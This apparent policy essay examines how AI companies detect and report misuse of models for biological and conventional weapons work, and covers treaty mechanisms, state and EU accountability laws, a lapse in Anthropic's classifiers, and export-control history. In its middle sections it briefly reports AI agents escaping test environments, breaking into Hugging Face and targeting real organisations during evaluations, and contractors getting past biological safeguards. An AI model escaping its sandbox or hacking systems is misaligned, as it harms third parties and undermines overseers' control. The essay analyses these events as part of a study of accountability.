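Some accounts of the cases were more definite than the evidence supported. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic had not drawn that conclusion. It described the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research by "state actors of concern", not of an imminent threat. In Gounder's summary of the smallpox-family case, the researcher was trying to make the viruses better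 at escaping immune defences, but according to Anthropic the application's stated aim was to weaken them. The same knowledge could serve either purpose, which may explain the difference.

### Whom to tell and what to withhold

Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and it decides what is appropriate. In the chikungunya case, it informed both. For the other four biological cases, it reports bans and improvements to its safeguards but does not specifically mention telling a government.

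It matters which government a company warns. If it warns the laboratory's own country, it may alert the programme it is worried about, or expose a scientist who has broken local rules by using a foreign model. If it warns a rival country, it supplies intelligence on foreign researchers whom the company has not accused of anything. A diplomat would have a minister's instructions on whom to warn, whereas Anthropic's staff had only the company's judgement of what was appropriate. The public does not know which governments Anthropic informed or what it told them.

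In the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said it was also withholding the specific agents and techniques, although it did name chikungunya. It explained that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not assert they intended harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. These are good reasons, because a public accusation of weapons work could end a scientist's career or endanger their life, and the scientist would have no obvious way to contest it.

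Anthropic disclosed more about the conventional weapons, naming the three countries and linking one Chinese user to research institutions including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. The difference in disclosure is defensible because rocket guidance software has fewer innocent explanations than a grant application about a virus.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the company's interpretation. If Koblentz knew the name of an institute, he could look up its publications and funding, but without it he can only say what the evidence doesn't prove. Secrecy also leaves a state that has done nothing wrong unable to defend itself. Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before it appeared. Their review offers some reassurance, but both are former US officials, and reviewing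 a report is different from auditing the records behind it.

Anthropic also had its own interests. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. It adds that an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation two days earlier, over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. The policy conclusions in Anthropic's report favour trusted access and the retention of user data, both of which the company already practised. These interests don't make the findings false, and the company also disclosed embarrassing facts that a pure advertisement would have left out, including the operator's quick return and Claude's help with the code.

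### Reactions from experts and governments

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publicly reporting the attempts. "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary," he wrote, in a comment that Gounder quotes. He thought it worse that no US policy requires anyone to evaluate frontier models for biological risks to national security. Gounder adds that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or issue the report.

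AI companies look for and disclose such cases voluntarily, so another company might have similar evidence and keep quiet, or never look for any. The public therefore cannot tell whether Claude attracts an unusual amount of this research or Anthropic is unusually willing to discuss it. The competitor whose model received the diverted requests could help answer that question, but no law requires it to.

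In the United States, the report strengthened existing calls for regulation. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar complained about relying on companies to block such weapons and wants a ban on "superintelligent" AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes growing demands for government review to replace the current voluntary consultations about risks between AI companies and federal officials. Weber instead called for limiting AI tools with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers. He said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that their scientists should not have such models.

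China's foreign ministry commented on related matters within days but did not address the report. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. He was answering a question about an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged continued limits on chip sales to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

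The next day, a Bloomberg journalist asked Guo how China assesses the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. According to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *中方如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), Guo replied that China takes the risks of AI seriously and had just published a new version of its AI safety framework. He added that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. Anthropic had not named any country in the biological cases, so China had no specific accusation to deny.

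### Where such a finding can go in international law

A government that received Anthropic's evidence would first have to decide whether it pointed to a breach of the BWC. Article I forbids states to develop or hold biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It does not mention research, and a military laboratory may lawfully study a dangerous virus to protect troops from it. The main legal difficulty is therefore the same uncertainty Koblentz raised about the purpose of the research.

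Article V commits parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty. A state can raise a concern privately or request a formal meeting of all the parties. Cuba requested a formal meeting in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and Russia requested one in 2022 over US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting settled the accusation.

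Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention allows a party that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, and the parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia lodged the first such complaint in October 2022. Its proposal for a commission of inquiry received two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions. A proposal needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, so a complaint against one of them or a close ally is unlikely to succeed.

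The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, which the General Assembly established in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed the following year. Any member state can trigger it by reporting possible use, and the Secretary-General can then send experts to take samples and interview witnesses, as happened in Syria in 2013 after reports of chemical attacks. Nobody has alleged that any of the research in Anthropic's report led to an attack, so this mechanism does not apply.

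The toxin cases could in theory also come under the CWC, because toxins are poisonous chemicals as well as biological products. One member state can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of a site in another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

Anthropic has no standing to call a meeting under Article V, lodge a complaint under Article VI or ask the Secretary-General to investigate. It can give its evidence to a government, which may act on it, keep it secret or use it in an unrelated negotiation. If the government did lodge a complaint, other states would reasonably ask to see the original records, which contain the names Anthropic withheld to protect the scientists.

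The BWC also has no inspectorate to follow up a tip, so a company that finds evidence of biological weapons work has no international office to report it to. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties in December 2026 that the treaty has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

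A company can report the Yemeni rocket case more directly. Volz writes that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia that the Security Council placed under an arms embargo in 2015. The Council assigned a panel of experts to investigate breaches and allowed it to gather information from states, UN bodies and other interested parties. A company can offer evidence to such a panel without going through a government, although the panel decides what to believe and only states can act on its findings.

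## Who can hold an AI company to account for these decisions today?

An AI company generally needs nobody's permission to decide who may use a model that could help someone build a weapon. Neither American state law nor the European Union's AI Act requires a licence before release. Mark Bovens described accountability as explanation, questioning, judgement and possible consequences, and these laws supply parts of it. Developers must explain how they manage CBRN risk, and they can be fined for misleading the public or breaking their own published rules. Of the three laws below, only the European one lets officials reject a company's judgement that its safeguards are good enough.

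| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
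| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

### Duties to publish and duties to be safe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Listed causes include "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

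The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews its safeguards before a release. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and any outside role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

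None of these duties specifies how safe a model must be. The company has to describe its approach to thresholds, but it decides where to set them. A cautious company lawyer has a reason to promise less, because a developer would comply by keeping minimal promises but could face a penalty for falling short of ambitious ones.

In California, the summaries that AI companies publish must cover catastrophic risk, and the legal definition of that risk refers to CBRN weapons. Sofi's April 2026 argument that no existing law specifically addresses companies' internal weapons evaluations is therefore slightly too strong. But a summary contains much less than the evaluation itself, and a company may redact it to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. The company must keep the redacted material for five years, which might help the state in a later dispute.

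The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it has no authority over releases. The California Legislature exempted both the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check what the office has learned. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers.

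New York's law will be similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). She had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the amendments aligned it with California's law. They removed a safety standard, though a vague one, that would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

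Under New York's amended RAISE Act, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports a penalty cap of $1 million per violation. New York goes further than California in one respect, because its Department of Financial Services gains broad power to write and enforce rules. The department could use that power to ask for more detail about weapons evaluations, though it is better known for supervising banks and insurers.

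### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act comes closer to a legal safety standard. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Requiring providers to mitigate risks is stronger than requiring them to describe their approach, but the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

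Much of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. CBRN risk is one of four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also give the office a report on each model, normally by the time the model reaches the market. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it.

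Under the code, a signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

Under the code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, as under California's law, but under the code the Commission can disagree. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will use these powers on CBRN risk.

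### Testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test frontier models because developers let them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing access for both bodies, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists their evaluations among the things the company has volunteered to do.

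Voluntary testing can still be demanding. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the online commentator thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. AISI also publishes findings that embarrass developers. That same month it revealed that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a hacking test. But neither institute can compel a company to repair a flaw, delay a release or keep providing access. A developer that disliked the results could withdraw without breaking any American or British law on AI.

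The US government has stronger tools. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. The order followed a report about hacking, but it restricted access by nationality, a traditional subject of export rules. The consequence was severe, yet no US statute had set out beforehand how safe Anthropic's model had to be.

### Investigations and lawsuits under general law

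Authorities have also used laws not written with AI and weapons in mind. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

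A company cannot simply decline to answer an agency's subpoena. But the FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it could more easily punish a developer that misrepresented its biological safeguards to customers than one that truthfully described weak ones.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because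 it exempts research.

The lawsuit and the European plans arose from hacking, and the FTC's inquiry has no publicly known link to a CBRN-related release decision. Hacking came first because a break-in has a victim who can complain and whose computers hold evidence. If a biological safeguard fails but nobody exploits the failure, there is no victim, and often no outsider knows about it.

Members of Congress have also asked questions, but with less leverage. A letter from individual members, unlike a committee's subpoena, carries no penalty for an incomplete answer. In a letter of 10 August 2026, Casar (2026) and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic 17 questions about three cases in which its models had hacked real organisations during tests. The company replied by the deadline two weeks later. On 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released its logs or fully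 answered most of the questions. He wrote that, without those logs, one of the company's assurances about safeguards was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

OpenAI published much more detail about the Hugging Face attack and gave outside researchers access to information about it, though it did not have to do either. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) makes this point about the published detail.

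### Eleven months without biological classifiers

A failure at Anthropic shows how these arrangements work when the risk is biological. The company disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that its biological classifiers, introduced in May 2025, had not checked exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

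A software flag meant only for internal use turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges for later review. Anyone looking for misuse would have had to search the raw transcripts.

Customers who want an exemption from the classifiers must pass Anthropic's manual vetting. The contractors effectively had the same exemption, but outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. Someone planning an attack could probably have found a job at one of these vendors. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate prepared answers.

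The Next Web does not explain what led Anthropic to discover the gap. An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview running without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

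To find out whether anyone had misused the larger gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses and no clearly concerning misuse.

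Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. The evidence supports that, provided Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations with other Claude models. People read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5's judgement, and outsiders cannot test it because they have no access to the transcripts. Anthropic also warned that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

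The failure also undermined an earlier risk assessment. In February, Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would help people with limited resources make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report counted real-time classifiers among the protections, but they were not running on the feedback platforms, which the company had not considered a source of risk. In August, Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk to "low".

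The public learned of the gap about four months after it closed. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi, who discusses the August report at length, mentions any authority that Anthropic told beforehand or that acted afterwards. California's law probably did not require a report, because a safeguard that was off for eleven months with no known harm does not meet its definition of a critical safety incident. That definition covers unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

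Other parts of SB 53 might apply, but each has a difficulty. The gap may have breached Anthropic's published framework, depending on what the framework promised about contractors, though the law was in force for only the last few months of the gap. The February rating proved too optimistic, but the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could cover it. The law's definition of deployment also excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which covers much of the contractors' work. Contractors were best placed to notice that the models were answering too freely, but lawmakers had dropped them from the whistleblower protections.

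Under Europe's code of practice, a signatory should update its report on a model if it has reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds. A gap of this size could be such a reason. But the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, after the gap had closed.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that elects most of the board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but has not done so. The existing outside reviews dealt with other sections of the reports. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

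METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on models that act against their developers' wishes. The reviewers explain their terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked their work. The arrangement was useful and apparently honest, but a reviewer can hold a company to account only weakly if the company can block its findings.

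### When a company changes its own rule

Much of the law described so far holds a company to its own framework, so it matters how easily the company can rewrite that framework. The clearest example of such a rewrite came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause.

Anthropic argued against unilateral commitments on the grounds that a developer that stops while others continue loses its market position and, with it, its influence over how the technology develops. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Sofi's account, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, accepted this diagnosis but replied that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push for stronger regulation. The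 Centre saw some steps in that direction but judged that the company's efforts "seem to lag behind what its own logic suggests".

Anthropic has since pointed to its support for SB 53 and a proposed Massachusetts law, and to its opposition to a federal override of state laws. This partly answers the Centre. But SB 53 doesn't require a pause or set a safety threshold that could trigger one, so supporting it does not replace what the company gave up. Anthropic's argument is also more convincing for a pause than for other safeguards, because a classifier keeps a company's own model from helping an attacker whatever its rivals do, at least while that model is ahead of the alternatives.

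Version 3.0 also introduced the periodic risk reports, whistleblower protections and a safety roadmap on which the company publicly grades itself. It calls for outside review in high-risk cases, although thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that for the risk reports, Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review. In Bovens's terms, the company committed to explaining more but removed the main consequence it had set for itself. The change had some value, since the classifier failure came to light in one of the new reports.

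Anthropic, which describes the policy as voluntary, kept revising it, putting version 3.2 into effect on 29 April 2026, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. Between the February and August reports, it also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

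There may be a good scientific case for the new wording, because expertise is probably what most groups lack. thezvi calls substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. Even so, the timing is awkward. A model that gives significant uplift seems close to one that can "significantly help", so on a plain reading the company changed the test when its models were at or near the old limit. thezvi no longer takes such policies literally. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay new frontier models, nine months after it dropped its duty to pause, fits the second expectation.

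California's SB 53 only slightly slows a company that wants to change its framework. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to accept the justification, and the company may lower its safeguards as long as it says so. Even this duty may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents.

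### Which parts of accountability exist

| Part of accountability | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | Published frameworks and risk summaries, with fuller reports to the EU's AI Office | A US duty to show officials the full CBRN evaluations |
| Answering questions | FTC subpoenas and the Commission's power to demand documents | A US body with weapons expertise that can compel answers about a release |
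| Facing judgement | Evaluation by the Commission, and testing by the US and UK institutes if the company agrees | An outside standard for how much help with CBRN weapons is too much |
| Facing consequences | Fines for misleading statements and broken frameworks, and the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model | A US penalty for releasing a dangerous model that the company described honestly, before anyone is hurt |
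| Keeping to a rule | California's duty to publish and justify changes | Anyone outside the company who must agree to a weaker rule |

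## How did export controls give companies a policing role?

Export controls are national laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Companies do much of the enforcement themselves. An exporter has to work out whether its product is controlled, find out who wants it and why, and stop the sale if something looks wrong. Exporters have this role by law, whereas an AI developer that blocks a biology question is mostly following its own policy.

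### One machine tool, from order to delivery

Suppose a US manufacturer receives a foreign order for a five-axis milling machine, which cuts complicated curved shapes very precisely. Both aircraft makers and weapons programmes buy such machines. The manufacturer first classifies the machine by comparing its specifications with the Commerce Control List, maintained by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Much of the list follows agreements between governments in bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules. If the company's engineers cannot tell which entry applies, they can ask BIS for a formal classification.

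The manufacturer then checks everyone involved in the sale, including the shipping agent and the factory that will use the machine, against government lists of restricted parties. It also asks what the machine will make, and the customer usually answers in a signed statement. BIS publishes warning signs for sales staff, such as a customer who declines routine installation and training, or one whose business has no use for such a precise machine. Staff who notice a warning sign must ask more questions, and they may not protect themselves by avoiding the answers.

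Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the machine, the destination, the user and the use. If it does, the manufacturer applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, for example on resale. The manufacturer must keep its records for five years. If it later finds that it broke the rules, it can report itself in the hope of a lower penalty. US law generally doesn't require it to do so, but a company that knows a machine left the country illegally may not keep servicing it without permission.

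Once a machine tool is installed abroad, its manufacturer usually has little control over what it is used to make. Some Japanese toolmakers fit a device that locks the machine if anyone moves it, but the device doesn't record what parts the machine makes. An AI developer could police its product more closely than a toolmaker if it runs the model on its own servers, but it has even less control than a toolmaker if it publishes the weights.

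### Goods on no list, and knowledge that crosses no border

A control list is always somewhat out of date, and weapons programmes also need ordinary pumps, valves and electronics. Catch-all controls therefore require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or for certain missiles. The US definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate ignorance. Under European Union rules, an exporter that is aware of such a use must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

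A government can also create the duty by telling the company about the risk. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this with an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular customer or transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these private letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese parties that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The arrangement makes sense because the seller knows what was ordered and the government may have intelligence about the buyer.

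The rules also cover knowledge, so emailing a controlled technical drawing to a foreign customer is an export, and so is explaining it over the telephone. Under US law, showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A US order about foreign users can therefore affect a company's foreign employees too.

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

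During the Cold War, Western governments and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. Its members had no common inspectorate and relied on national officials, who in turn relied on what exporters told them.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controllers. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, but Toshiba Machine falsely described the machines to Japan's trade ministry, which allowed the export. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983.

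A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported the scheme to CoCom in 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the allegation, and the ministry initially accepted the denial. A Norwegian police investigation produced firmer evidence, and the affair became public in 1987. American officials said the machines would make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. The size of the damage is disputed because Soviet submarines were becoming quieter before the machines arrived.

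A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two of its managers suspended sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned over the case, and in 1988 the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years and excluded the parent company from most federal contracts. Japan raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five and allowed the ministry to ban an offender from exporting for up to three years. The government also pressed exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. Norway passed a new export control act in December 1987.

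Governments had too few inspectors to examine every machine, so they made it riskier for companies to lie and gave them reasons to check their own sales.

### A. Q. Khan's shopping in Europe

Abdul Qadeer Khan's purchases for Pakistan exposed a different weakness, because many of his suppliers broke no law. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. He left the Netherlands in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts.

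Pakistan then bought what it needed from those companies and others like them. A Dutch firm supplied thousands of hardened steel tubes. Swiss firms sold valves and gas-handling equipment, and a British subsidiary of an American company sold power supplies. Export lists at the time covered complete centrifuges but few of their components. Dutch officials objected to the sale of the tubes, but the tubes were not on any list and the company kept delivering them. Britain added the power supplies to its controls in 1978, after some had already reached Pakistan.

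Governments spent the next two decades extending the law. In 1984 nuclear suppliers agreed on a more detailed list of centrifuge parts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also bought heavily from Western companies, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted controls on dual-use goods. The United States introduced catch-all controls in the early 1990s, and the European Community's version took effect in 1995. Nuclear vendors later wrote their own code of conduct.

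By then Khan was selling as well as buying. His network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had parts for Libya made in a Malaysian factory whose owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law at the time. Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on television the following February. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months later, requiring every state to have export controls. Malaysia passed its own law in 2010.

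Catch-all controls would have let Dutch officials stop the export of the tubes by telling the company what they were for. The controls would have been less useful against the Malaysian factory if its owners really believed the explanation they gave.

### Penalties and the reward for confessing

US regulators can fine a company for an illegal export even if it made an honest mistake. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* put at $364,992.

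Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid that maximum in February 2026. BIS alleged that the company and its South Korean subsidiary had sent controlled equipment to a restricted Chinese company without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials Over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports*. The $252.5 million penalty was twice the value of the sales. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that Applied Materials must also carry out two internal audits, and that BIS can ban it from exporting for three years if it breaks the settlement.

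The German engineering group Bosch received more lenient treatment a few months later. BIS alleged 109 violations involving shipments to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated, so BIS halved the penalty, to $36 million, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The law firm describes the breaches as non-wilful, but BIS said Bosch had missed several chances to notice and avoid them.

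A company that reports its own violation can still be fined. Exyte, another German company, disclosed its Chinese subsidiary's dealings with the chipmaker SMIC and paid $1.5 million, though the maximum was over $5 million. Its goods belonged to a broad class that usually needs no licence, as Torres Trade Law points out, but the buyer was on a restricted list. Troutman Pepper Locke reports, however, that according to BIS nearly all past disclosures ended with a warning letter or no action.

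### How well does compliance work?

Nobody can calculate how many illegal exports companies prevent, because refused sales leave little public trace and some breaches are never detected. The known cases show some ordinary ways that compliance systems fail. In the case that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe, the exporter's screening software missed a restricted Chinese firm because of a data-entry error. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, disclosed 19 alleged violations from 2017 to 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Some problems had evidently lasted years, even though the company's cameras were plainly on the control list.

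The war in Ukraine tested compliance more severely. In 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component. Only about 80 kinds were subject to US export controls, so companies could once sell most of the components freely. Some may also have reached Russia before governments tightened the rules. Buyers keep trying; Anthropic, for example, found a user at a Moscow design bureau seeking goods despite European controls. Compliance probably raises a determined state's costs and slows its work, but it does not reliably stop the state.

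The rules can also make companies too cautious. A supplier may face a large fine and bad publicity if it accepts the wrong customer, but loses only one sale if it refuses a lawful one, so refusing a small order from a risky country is often cheaper. The clearest evidence comes from economic sanctions, a related field with similar penalties. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped supplying dressings for Iranian patients with a rare disease that blisters the skin. The company decided not to do business with Iran even though American law exempted medical goods.

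Officials can correct some of this by granting a licence or confirming in writing that a sale doesn't need one, but they cannot force a private company to sell. A patient or scientist refused by a supplier usually has nobody to appeal to.

### How far the rules reach AI

American export law regulates the hardware for AI much more firmly than it regulates finished models.

| What a company supplies | US position in early December 2026 |
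|---|---|
| Published model weights | Outside the export rules, like other published information |
| Unpublished model weights | No control-list entry of their own, though general rules on weapons uses and restricted parties probably apply |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Unsettled, after an 18-day licence requirement for two models in June |
| A model's answers | No specific rule |
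| Advanced chips | Licence needed for China and several other countries, and for some data centres elsewhere that serve Chinese companies |

Published information is exempt because a licence cannot restrict what anyone can already read, and because governments are wary of licensing open science and speech. As a result, an AI company may need a licence to send its secret model weights to one foreign laboratory but not to post them for the whole world, even though nobody can reverse a public release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

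In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a control-list entry for the unpublished weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced by press release that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS never enforced it. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

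### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

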